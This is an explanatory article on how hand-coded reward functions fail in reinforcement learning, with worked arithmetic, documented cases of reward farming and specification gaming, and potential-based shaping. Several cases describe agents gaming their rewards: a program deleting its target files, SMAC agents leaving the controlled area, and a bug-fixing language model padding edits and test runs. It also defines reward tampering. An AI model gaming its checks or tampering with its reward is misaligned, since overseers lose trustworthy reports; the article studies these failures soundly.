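# How Hand-Coded Reward Functions Fail in Reinforcement Learning

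## Hand-coded reward functions and what counts as a failure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a high total numerical reward. Researchers call the program the agent and everything it acts on the environment, which may be a video game, a simulated robot with its surroundings or a real machine. The method has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, and companies now use it to teach large language models mathematics and programming. The designer often writes the reward as a few lines of code, called a hand-coded reward function, and the agent learns whatever behaviour that code rewards. That behaviour may differ from the intended task, which is what the designer wanted done.

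### States, actions and return

Training runs in time steps. At each step the environment is in some state (for a robot, the position of every joint and object), the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the new state depends only on the current state, the action, and possibly chance. The reward function then turns what happened into a number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which today is usually a neural network. An episode is a run from a starting state to an end.

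The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)·r_T

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, T is the number of steps, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to one now. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average return. The designer's other wishes affect this calculation only if the designer has built them into the reward or the environment.

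### A reward for putting a block on a shelf

Suppose a designer wants a simulated robot arm to pick up a block and set it on a shelf one metre away. A first attempt at the reward might look like this (the example is invented, but its ingredients are ordinary ones):

```
def reward(state, action):
    r = -0.1 * horizontal_distance(state.block, state.shelf)
    if state.gripper_just_closed_on_block:
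        r += 1
    r -= 0.01 * energy_used(action)
    if state.block_height > SHELF_HEIGHT:
        r += 10
        end_episode()
    return r
```

The distance term gives the agent something to learn from before it first receives the success bonus, since an arm that moves at random will almost never put the block on the shelf. Extra reward for intermediate progress is called a shaping reward. The grasp bonus serves the same purpose, but it rewards an event that can recur, because the code doesn't prevent the arm from letting go and grasping again. The energy term is a penalty meant to discourage violent movement, and its weight of 0.01 is a guess about how much smooth movement matters compared with a grasp or a success. The condition on the block's height is the success check, which determines whether the task counts as done. All of these terms depend on positions, contacts and forces computed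 by the simulator, so any error in the block's computed height carries over into a reward function that uses it.

Discounting changes the relative value of a grasp, which earns a reward of 1, and success, which earns 10. With γ = 0.99, a grasp at step 20 adds 0.83 to the return measured from the start of the episode, and a success at step 50 adds 6.11. With γ = 0.9, the same grasp adds 0.135 and the same success only 0.057, so the grasp is worth more than twice as much as the success.

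The code also has a plain mistake in its success check, which compares heights and ignores the block's horizontal position. An arm that grasps the block at step 20 and lifts it on the spot could pass the check at, say, step 30, while an arm that carries it to the shelf arrives at step 50. The comparison below assumes γ = 0.99 and a steady carrying speed.

| Part of the return | Carries the block to the shelf | Lifts the block on the spot |
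|---|---|---|
| Success bonus | 6.11 | 7.47 |
| Grasp bonus | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Distance term | −2.90 | −2.60 |
| Total before energy | 4.04 | 5.70 |

The energy penalty is presumably smaller for the shorter movement, which would widen the gap. An agent that learns well from this reward function will lift the block and ignore the shelf.

### Reward hacking, poor learning and tampering

That behaviour would be reward hacking, which means obtaining high reward without accomplishing the intended task. It is also called specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, an essay from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". One of their examples is close to the invented one. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded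 it for the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking.

The definition depends on what the designer intended, and intentions are often vague until something violates them. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played a move that experts found bizarre but that turned out to be excellent, and nobody called it a hack. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped block on the same spectrum of unexpected solutions and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. Whether a loophole counts as a failure also depends on the researcher's purpose. A researcher who uses a video game only to compare learning algorithms may be pleased when the agent finds a loophole, because it shows that the algorithm is good at raising the score. Theorists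 have since defined hackable rewards formally, but their definitions also require a true reward function to compare with the written one.

Hand-coded reward functions differ from reward models, which are neural networks trained on human judgements, such as a person's choice between two video clips of the agent's behaviour. Agents exploit errors in both. A reward model's errors come from limited feedback and poor generalisation, and more feedback can correct them, whereas a hand-coded function's errors are in code that somebody wrote and can reread.

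An agent can also fail because it learns badly. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out that an agent with a correct reward function can still behave incorrectly because rewards are too rare or of the wrong order of magnitude, training stalls, or the agent explores too little. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of accidents in machine learning, offers a useful way to separate these failures from reward hacking. It counts an objective as wrong if maximising it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Longer training or a better algorithm may therefore fix the problem when the arm never finds the block, but if the arm lifts the block on the spot, a better algorithm will only make it learn to do so sooner.

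When an agent fails to do the task, the designer in practice looks at the return. A low return suggests poor learning, and a high one suggests a hack. But "high" needs a comparison. A robot arm that stands still to save energy may earn more than one that is still learning and moves clumsily, but much less than one that succeeds. The designer then has to work out whether standing still is the best the reward allows or only the best the agent has found. Weak learning can also hide a fault in the reward. Krakovna and colleagues note that a poorer algorithm may miss an intricate exploit and end up closer to what the designer wanted. The same reward function may therefore work with one algorithm and fail with a stronger one.

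Amodei and colleagues distinguish one more failure, the side effect, which people easily confuse with reward hacking. A robot whose objective doesn't account for a vase may knock it over while moving a box across the room. The robot has still completed the intended task, whereas in reward hacking the task remains undone.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, and explicitly excludes gaming a reward function that stays intact. The process includes the program that computes the reward, the sensors or data that feed it, and sometimes a channel through which people update the program. In the paper's running example, a small grid world, the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks.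 An agent would be tampering with the reward function if it rewrote the formula so that rocks increased the reward, and with the function's input if it fed the program false data about the goal area.

Researchers use the term "reward hacking" differently. Leike and colleagues treat gaming and tampering as two sources of it, and Amodei and colleagues also discuss both under that name. The narrower usage, which separates the two, is more practical for hand-coded rewards because they need different repairs. The designer has to write a more accurate reward to prevent gaming. Tampering may instead require protecting the software and hardware that compute the reward, as Leike and colleagues observe, because even the most accurate formula doesn't help if the agent can overwrite it.

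Everitt and colleagues judged that the agents of their day mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, and expected the problem to grow with capability. But something very like tampering had already occurred in evolutionary search, a much cruder method. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in automatic program repair that copied and mutated candidate programs, then selected among them with a fitness function, the evolutionary counterpart of a reward function. The function compared each program's output with target files stored on disk. One candidate deleted the target files when it ran, and the test code then gave perfect scores to it and its peers. This required no planning, because the programs under test had access to the files and random variation was enough to produce one that deleted them.

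### Flawed rewards and unstated constraints

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes from machine learning researchers, divides reward hacking into two broad groups. In the first, the reward signal is flawed, and the agent does something that the scoring rules allow but the designer did not want. In the racing game CoastRunners, for example, the boat circled to hit the same targets instead of finishing the course. In the second, the scoring may be reasonable, but the environment leaves constraints unstated, and the agent avoids the challenge through a glitch or an omission. The first kind of failure generally calls for a new reward, and the second for a bug fix or an explicit rule.

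The groups overlap, and Dharna and colleagues describe two cases that could belong to either. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, researchers rewarded one team of agents for staying hidden and the other for finding them. The hiders had a head start, and in early versions the playing area had no edge. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever, always keeping it between themselves and the seekers. One can blame the unbounded environment or the reward, which the hiders earned for staying out of sight at any distance. The researchers changed both, walling in the playing area and adding a penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues classify the case as an environment failure but admit that it could as easily have gone in the other group.

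Their other border case comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit. Rewards rose during training, and the researchers thought it was going well until they looked at the agents' behaviour. The agents had learned to run out of the zone in which the training software controlled the units. Outside it, the game's built-in computer player took over and fought competently. The researchers repaired the boundary logic so that the built-in player could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues remark that the case would have belonged with the flawed rewards if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for handing over control. Whether this case counts as a flawed reward therefore depends on which repair the researchers chose.

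The reward and the environment specify the task jointly. A designer could fix the block-lifting arm by adding the block's position to the success check, or by restricting the arm so that it can rise above shelf height only beside the shelf. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use "task specification" to cover the training environment as well as the reward. They count even an exploited simulator bug as a specification error, because the designer had assumed, probably without noticing, that the simulated physics would hold. The two groups are still useful for deciding where to look first. But a designer who reads only the reward code will miss a lot, because the code often does not show whether a bonus can recur or whether an object can pass through a wall.

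### The collected cases and their limits

Much of the public evidence on reward hacking consists of collected cases. In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, merged several lists into one public table with 30 initial examples and a submission form. The table had around 60 examples by the time of the 2020 DeepMind essay, and over 70 by the time of AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*. She checks whether submissions fit the definition, and looks for clear hacks rather than merely poor solutions.

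Lehman and colleagues collected anecdotes by sending a call to the mailing lists of people who work on digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32, which cover the work of over 50 researchers. Only two of their four categories, badly chosen fitness functions and exploited bugs, concern failures of specification. The other two cover solutions that exceeded expectations and resemblances to biology. Unlike reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search typically scores a whole candidate at once, with no discounting of step-by-step rewards, so its cases are good evidence about success checks and simulators but less useful for understanding discounting.

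The collection by Dharna and colleagues extends that work to other fields of machine learning. It contains 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented and told by the scientists themselves. The others come from interviews and publications, and the original researchers supplied or clarified details for some of them. Only some of the 26 anecdotes concern hand-coded rewards. Twelve are classed as reward hacking, six in each group, and even these include an agent that fooled human judges, an image-translation system and a language model in a safety evaluation. Many of the rest are about successes, such as AlphaGo, or about language models.

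The collections also cannot be added together, because they overlap. The CoastRunners boat appears in both the DeepMind essay and *AI Finds A Way*, and Krakovna is an author of both. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped write both anecdote collections, and Krakovna's table drew on Lehman's list from the beginning.

The more serious limit is that none of these works gives a failure rate. Calculating one would require the total number of reward functions that people wrote and trained agents on, which nobody recorded. The collections include these cases because they were striking. Lehman and colleagues call their own selection "greatest hits", and such a list leaves out uneventful training runs, which makes failures seem more common.

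Other factors lower the number of recorded failures. Researchers usually report the final successful experiment and leave out the faulty rewards they fixed along the way, a complaint Lehman and colleagues make about their own field. Reward hacking inside a larger system can also often go undetected, according to Amodei and colleagues. Anyone who watches the video can see a boat going round in circles, but a robot that grips slightly too hard because its reward favours doing so may never be recorded as a failure. It is hard to say which of these biases is larger.

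Lehman and colleagues infer from the diversity and abundance of their examples that surprise is common in digital evolution, and Dharna and colleagues write that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. Both groups have long experience in the field and may well be right, but selected anecdotes cannot establish how common such behaviour is. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners as a next step, but a survey would still rely on self-reports. To measure the rate, someone would have to fix a set of tasks and reward functions in advance, train agents on all of them and count every run, including those with no unexpected behaviour.

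The selection of cases matters much less for understanding how failures happen. One well-documented case is enough to show that a given fault can occur, and where the reward function is known, anyone can redo the arithmetic and see why the exploit earned more reward than the task.

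## Rewards that can be collected again and again

The invented robot arm can get a higher return than it would by lifting the block on the spot, because it can collect the grasp bonus of 1 repeatedly. Suppose the episode has no time limit, and the arm first grasps the block at step 20, then lets go and grasps it again every five steps. With γ = 0.99, the grasps add 16.86 to the return. The distance term subtracts 10 because the block never gets closer to the shelf, which leaves 6.86 before the energy term. Lifting the block on the spot earned 5.70 and carrying it to the shelf earned 4.04, so the arm does best by opening and closing its gripper forever.

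Researchers use "farming" to mean collecting the same reward repeatedly instead of moving on with the task. An agent can farm any event that gives reward and can recur, but farming is the best policy only if the repetitions are worth more than finishing the task. A designer can often check whether they are before training.

### What a loop is worth

Suppose a loop takes k steps and pays r at the end of each round. At the outset the first payment is worth rγ^k, the second rγ^(2k), and so on, because every further round multiplies the value by γ^k again. The payments form a geometric series with the sum

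V = rγ^k + rγ^(2k) + rγ^(3k) + … = rγ^k / (1 − γ^k)

This formula multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k. The return defined earlier uses γ^(k−1), which makes every value larger by the same small factor and so doesn't change how the values compare.

With r = 3 and k = 20, the loop is worth about 13.5 at γ = 0.99 and about 148 at γ = 0.999. For γ close to 1, the value is roughly the average reward per step, r/k, divided by 1 − γ. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 divides 1 − γ by ten, which makes the loop roughly ten times as valuable.

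If there is also a finish that gives a bonus B and ends the episode, and the route to it also gives 3 every 20 steps, an agent heading for the finish collects the same reward along the way as it would in the loop. On arrival it receives B and gives up V, the value of all the rounds it could still have run. Finishing is therefore better only if B exceeds V, however long the route is. A bonus of 50 is enough at γ = 0.99 but far too small at γ = 0.999, and the preference flips just above 0.997. Changing the discount factor can therefore create the failure even if the reward function stays the same.

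A low discount factor makes distant rewards almost worthless, so designers have good reason to raise it. In the table, the finish is 500 steps away and gives a reward of 50.

| γ | Value of the loop | Value of the bonus at the start | Advantage of finishing over looping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 13.5 | 0.33 | +0.24 |
| 0.995 | 28.4 | 4.08 | +1.76 |
| 0.999 | 148.4 | 30.3 | −59.7 |

At γ = 0.99, finishing is only slightly better than looping, and a learning algorithm may not detect the difference because returns vary by chance. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the bonus count from the start, but it increases the return from looping even more.

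If the route gives less reward than the loop, the bonus must be even larger. For a 100-step route with no reward along the way, the finishing bonus must be about 37 at γ = 0.99 and about 164 at γ = 0.999. A time limit lowers the value of the loop, but perhaps not by enough. In an undiscounted episode of 1,000 steps, the agent can still complete 50 rounds and collect a total reward of 150.

### The lagoon in CoastRunners

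The boat in CoastRunners is the best-known case of farming. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, reports that the company included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the informal goal of finishing.

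The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally. The game's score counts late and early points equally, so the lagoon's advantage did not depend on discounting. OpenAI did not report the points per target, how long the targets took to reappear or the discount factor, so the formula above can't be applied to this case.

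The same scoring rule had caused no trouble with human players, who know that winning is the point of a race. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or the track had had no lagoon. So a designer would have had to study the map and the timing of the targets to foresee the problem.

OpenAI proposed remedies that mostly replace the hand-coded reward. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race, or people could rate its episodes. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of such feedback might have prevented the circling. A third idea was to infer a common-sense reward from many similar games, though Clark and Amodei warned that this could also go wrong. They did not report testing any of these remedies on CoastRunners.

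### Early levels in NetHack

An agent can also end up repeating a loop of rewards because it can't reach the goal. To win NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, a player has to descend through around 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface, which players call ascending. A player who dies has to start again in a new dungeon. Ascending is so rare that an agent rewarded only for that would have nothing to learn from, so researchers often train agents on the game's score, which includes points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper.

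The NetHack Challenge at NeurIPS 2021, a machine learning conference, ranked entries by their number of ascensions, or wins, with ties broken by median score. Nobody ascended, so median score decided the ranking. According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents learned to "camp" in the early levels and kill monsters there repeatedly.

Teams seem to have designed some of this behaviour deliberately. The organisers' report, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), describes the restriction of agents to the top levels as intentional and says that many teams pursued score at the expense of progress. The top three entries were hand-coded programs that used no reinforcement learning. The best entry in the neural category also largely stayed on the first level, but its neural network controlled only fighting, while hand-written rules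 handled exploration, so its programmers presumably chose the level. The score had the same fault whether an algorithm or a team exploited it, but the case is weaker evidence about what trained agents discover by themselves than the word "learned" implies.

The teams' choice made sense under the rules. The competition rotated the characters' roles, and some, such as the Tourist and the Healer, are much weaker than others. Because a few exceptional games barely change a median, teams had a strong incentive to improve their weak characters' results. Staying near the surface protected these characters from dangerous monsters, but it probably also contributed to the many deaths from starvation, because agents that don't explore run out of food.

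Ascension was already worth a lot of points. Hambro and colleagues give an average of 6.98 million points for human games that ended in ascension, against a median of 5,300 for the winning entry. A program that ascended in one game out of about 1,300 and scored nothing in the rest would have had an average score equal to the winner's median. At that rate, it would have ascended about nine times in the 12,288 games that a finalist could play in the test phase. No entry ascended at all, so a larger bonus for ascending would have made no difference.

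### Regenerating shields in StarCraft II

An agent can also farm rewards first and still finish the task later. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduces a benchmark, SMAC, in which the aim is to win as many battles as possible. SMAC offers a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, but its default setting also rewards damage and kills. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) gives the usual values. At each step, all agents receive 1 for each health or shield point the enemy lost, plus 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning. The software then scales the reward so that the highest possible return is nominally 20.

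Policies can exceed the nominal maximum reward because some enemies recover. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's factions, have shields that regenerate when they take no new damage. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the trained policies exploited this by repeatedly letting the shields recover and damaging them again when they could have eliminated the units.

A simplified example shows how agents can earn more reward by waiting. Suppose one enemy remains, with its shield down and almost no health. Killing it at once earns 210 before scaling, 10 for the kill and 200 for the win. If the agents instead wait m steps while the shield regains 50 points, then shoot it down and kill the unit, they earn 260γ^m. Waiting therefore earns more for up to 21 steps at γ = 0.99 and up to 213 steps at γ = 0.999. The example ignores the time spent shooting and the risk of losing the battle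 while waiting. SMAC counts a battle that runs out of time as a defeat, so the agents have a reason to win eventually. Samvelyan does not say how often they still won.

In a closely related case, the agents did win. SMAClite is a simplified reimplementation of SMAC that runs without the commercial game. In one of its battles, each side has a medivac, a flying unit that heals others. Michalski (2023), in a blog post also titled *SMAClite*, describes agents that attacked the enemy medivac only when it was the last enemy left, because they could earn more reward by removing the health it restored. They won the battle he shows with two marines and their own medivac surviving, so someone who looked only at the wins would have missed this behaviour. But their returns exceeded the theoretical maximum, which is an obvious warning. The developers left the behaviour in place because they found it interesting.

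Michalski adds that this does not happen in the original SMAC, where enemy healing brings a negative reward. His claim is hard to reconcile with the SMAClite paper, which he co-wrote and which says that returns in SMAC may exceed the maximum of 20 through regeneration. If SMAC subtracted every recovered point in full, the undiscounted return could not exceed that maximum. The two statements might refer to different versions or settings of SMAC.

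### Repairs and their cost in learning speed

The most direct fix is to reward an event only once per episode. For the robot arm, this would cut the grasps' contribution from 16.86 to 0.83. The code then has to record which rewards it has already given, and the agent should be able to observe that record. Otherwise the same grasp earns 1 one time and nothing the next for no reason the agent can detect, which makes learning harder. The fix also removes useful feedback. An arm that drops the block early in training gets no reward for picking it up again, even though it needs the practice. Hambro and colleagues suggest a similar approach for NetHack, using a metric based on achievements that serve as checkpoints, but they had not tried it.

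Instead of giving the reward only once, a designer can cap the total, for example at m rounds of the loop. This keeps some reward for repeated practice, but an agent next to the finish still prefers to farm first whenever V exceeds B, just as it did without the cap. The m rounds are worth V(1 − γ^(mk)), and running them before finishing reduces the value of the bonus by B(1 − γ^(mk)). With a bonus of 50, γ = 0.999 and a cap of ten rounds, the agent earns about 68 by running all ten rounds and finishing 200 steps late, compared with 50 for finishing immediately. The cap does guarantee that the farming ends. A lower cap shortens the delay, but the agent may then use up the capped rewards before it gets near the finish and have no guidance for the rest of the episode.

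Some designers penalize every time step. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments, subtracts 1 at every step and usually gives 50 for reaching the goal. An agent circling in a loop that collected a reward of 3 every 20 steps would then have a net loss of 17 per round. The penalty does little to speed up early learning, though, because an agent that has not yet found the goal loses 1 per step whatever it does.

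Paying only for net change attacks the loop itself. The reward function pays for lost enemy health and subtracts the same amount when the enemy recovers it, so a full cycle of recovery and damage adds up to zero. With discounting, the cycle even loses a little, because the subtraction comes before the payment. The agent still gets feedback at most steps of a fight, so this repair probably costs the least in learning speed. (Potential-based shaping is a more general version that takes the discount factor into account.)

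A net-change reward penalizes agents even when things recover for reasons unrelated to farming. Samvelyan and colleagues report that the best strategy in several battles against Zealots, a Protoss unit, is to make them give chase while keeping enough distance to avoid damage. If the Zealots' shields regenerate during the retreat, the reward penalizes the agents for a good tactic, and early in training they may receive that penalty long before they win. A similar rule in CoastRunners would subtract points whenever a target reappeared, even if the boat had properly moved on.

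The remaining option is to reward only the outcome. This removes the loop, since no intermediate event earns a reward, but the agent has to succeed by chance before it can learn anything about success. That may be acceptable in easy SMAC battles, but it would have given every entry in the 2021 NetHack competition a return of zero.

Between these extremes, a designer can reward intermediate events that cannot recur, such as the death of an enemy unit in a SMAC battle. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a setting that keeps the 10 points per kill but drops the reward for damage, and describes the resulting signal as markedly reduced. Agents that wound an enemy without killing it get no reward to learn from.

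More frequent rewards do not always speed up learning. In the SMAC battle called corridor, six units face 24 enemies and have to block a narrow passage before they fight. All three algorithms that Samvelyan and colleagues tested there tended to settle for damaging enemies instead of moving to the passage first. The most successful algorithm had a median win rate of 0% over 12 training runs, although one run reached 75%. This was a failure of exploration, since winning earned more reward but the agents rarely discovered how to win. The immediate reward for damage contributed by reinforcing the weaker strategy.

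Rewarding the outcome doesn't rule out other exploits either. According to Jakob Foerster, another of SMAC's designers, the SMAC agents that ran out of the controlled area and let the game's built-in player fight for them were training without reward shaping. A reward for winning is the same whether the agents or the built-in player fight the battle. Leaving was also much easier to learn than coordinating several units in combat.

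Dharna and colleagues present the two SMAC exploits as a sequence, in which the agents escaped from the controlled area after the designers had changed the software to remove the shield exploit. Foerster's account, printed in the same paper, does not fit that order well. He places the escape in the first experiments, and training without shaping had no damage reward to fix. The main text of the 2019 SMAC paper describes both reward settings but mentions neither exploit, so it does not settle the question. Because the order is unknown, the two exploits are not evidence that closing one loophole drove the agents to the other.

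## Shaping rewards that agents farm

The damage reward in SMAC and the robot arm's grasp bonus are both shaping rewards. Designers add them because the reward for the task itself often comes too rarely for an agent to learn from. Suppose an agent has to make 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time, before it gets any reward. If it chooses at random, it will succeed about once in a trillion episodes (4²⁰). All the other episodes have a return of zero, so comparing their returns doesn't show which choices were better.

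Rare rewards are hard to learn from even after the agent has reached one. The designer has to set γ close to 1 so that a distant reward counts, and the agent then has to work out which of its many earlier actions led to it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) gives this as a main reason for shaping. With a good shaping term, the agent finds out much sooner whether an action helped.

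Shaping comes from animal training. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes a trainer teaching a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and then for bringing them. A trainer can keep adjusting the rewards as the dog improves, but Parr doubts that this is practical with robots and algorithms. A hand-coded reward function usually stays the same throughout training, so the agent can still collect a bonus for the first step long after learning it.

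Training maximises the sum r + F, where r is the base reward for the task and F is the shaping reward. It treats F the same way as r, even though F is meant only as a hint. Until the agent first succeeds, r is the same whatever the agent does, so F alone determines what it learns.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models, describes such a case in a model trained to fix software bugs. Training compared the model's attempts within groups, but in many groups every attempt scored zero, which left nothing to learn from. The developers added points for editing a file, running the tests and producing a diff, which is a list of changes to the code. The scores now differed and training could continue, but the model learned to make more edits, test runs and diffs without fixing the bugs. *What Broke & Why* blames the choice of shaping rewards rather than shaping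 itself, since the added points did solve the problem of identical scores.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an early case, in which an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In Randløv and Alstrøm's first experiments, the agent earned reward when it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it moved away from it. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, and "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's 2016 slides on shaping). Randløv and Alstrøm eventually solved both balancing and driving.

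Later accounts often change the details. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes small circles and a reward for moving near the goal. Parr's slides describe a reward for balancing and an agent that goes in circles if turning towards the goal is risky. The passage Klassen quotes supports neither version.

The quoted passage doesn't give the reward formula, but an example shows how circling can earn reward. Suppose the agent earns 1 for every metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. It rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, centred 1,000 metres from the goal, so its distance from the goal varies between 970 and 1,030 metres. Each lap earns it 60 on the half that brings it closer, and it loses nothing on the other half. If the rule also subtracts 1 for every metre the agent moves away, the two halves cancel and the lap earns 0. The table leaves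 out discounting and any bonus for arriving.

| Reward rule | One lap | 17 laps | Riding straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 per metre gained, 0 per metre lost | 60 | 1,020 | 1,000 |
| +1 per metre gained, −1 per metre lost | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Under the faulty rule, circling earns more in total than the direct ride after about 3.2 kilometres. But the agent earns faster while riding straight, at 1 per metre, than on a circle of any size, at about 0.32 per metre. If later rewards count for less, the best policy is to ride most of the way and then circle just short of the goal, unless the reward for arriving is worth more than the remaining laps. Randløv and Alstrøm's agent circled its starting point. If their reward worked in a similar way, the agent had probably found a loop that earned reward before it had learned to hold a course, so incomplete learning was partly to blame.

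Some current benchmarks use the corrected rule. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* environments, the reward at each step is (D_last − D_now)β, where D is the distance to the goal and β scales the reward. The agent loses as much by retreating a metre as it gains by advancing one.

### Staying on the ball

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* credits the best-known soccer case to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. A soccer-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate rapidly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the robot was switching between two states, touching the ball and not touching it. It earned a reward each time it touched the ball again and lost nothing when it broke contact. A deduction for breaking contact would have removed the gain, as it does for the bicycle.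 These accounts don't give the size of the reward or the number of touches, so they don't show how much the agent gained.

*Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016) gives numbers for a similar case in RoboCup, a robot soccer competition. Its striker received small rewards for moving to the ball and for dribbling far from the goal. In the experiment, the striker's team was behind, which reduced the striker's reward at every step. The striker dribbled at first, then settled on standing on the ball and collecting the small rewards. It averaged 1.7 goals, while a striker trained with the paper's own method, which pushes the agent to reach a minimum level of reward, scored 74.

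The second striker, which scored goals, also earned much more reward. Its average was well above the required minimum, while the first striker averaged −0.3, well below it. Standing on the ball was therefore the best policy the first striker had found, but not the best one possible under the shaped reward. This differs from cases where repeating a loop earns more reward than completing the task.

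### Watching the water in Pokémon Red

In the video game Pokémon Red, an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a major reward, such as a badge for beating a gym leader. In an account that Dharna and colleagues reprint, the programmer Whidden describes rewarding an agent for seeing new screens. The software compared each screen with an index of shrunken screenshots. If none was similar enough, it rewarded the agent and added the screen to the index.

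This worked at first, and the agent quickly learned to leave the starting room. Outside, it stayed in one part of the starting town, where the water and flowers were animated and characters walked around. Their movements kept producing screens that were not yet in the index, so the agent could earn rewards there much more easily than by travelling to the next town. Whidden then required a screen to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. The animations stopped earning repeated rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

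The index already let the agent earn each reward only once, but its test for whether two screens were the same was weak. Ten animated objects with four images each can produce about a million combinations (4¹⁰), and the agent can see many of them by standing still. Raising the threshold for counting a screen as new helps as long as the animation changes the screen less than real progress does. If the threshold is too high, the agent earns nothing for entering a new room that looks like an old one.

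Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that keeps watching a screen of unpredictable images. Dharna and colleagues attribute the Pokémon case to the combination of a novelty reward, random animation and an agent that observes raw pixels. An agent given only a description such as "flowers present" would not have this problem, but they warn that it might find endless novelty in the descriptions instead.

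Penalizing lost progress works for the bicycle, but it has no obvious equivalent here because the agent can't lose a screen it has already seen.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng and colleagues found a general form of shaping that removes the profit from every loop. The designer chooses a function Φ (phi), called the potential, which gives each state a value. The potential might be minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the shaping reward

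F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding this term to the reward of any Markov decision process does not change which policies are optimal. This holds for any function Φ of the state, including a very bad one.

The proof is easiest to see by adding up an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. With shaping, the return is

G′ = [r₁ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[r₂ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[r_T + γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

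The base rewards add up to the original return G. Multiplying out the brackets and sorting the remaining terms by state gives

G′ = G − Φ(s₀) + [γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + … + γ^T·Φ(s_T)

Each state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it drops out. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. What remains is

G′ = G − Φ(s₀) + γ^T·Φ(s_T)

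If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, the last term disappears. In a task that never ends, it shrinks towards zero as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. The return then differs from the original only by Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot affect. If one policy earned 3 more than another before shaping, it still earns 3 more afterwards. As Klassen points out, the method therefore preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

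Klassen's slides prove the theorem with Q-values. The optimal Q-value Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which E stands for the average over chance outcomes:

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

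Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, and its solution is Q* − Φ. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

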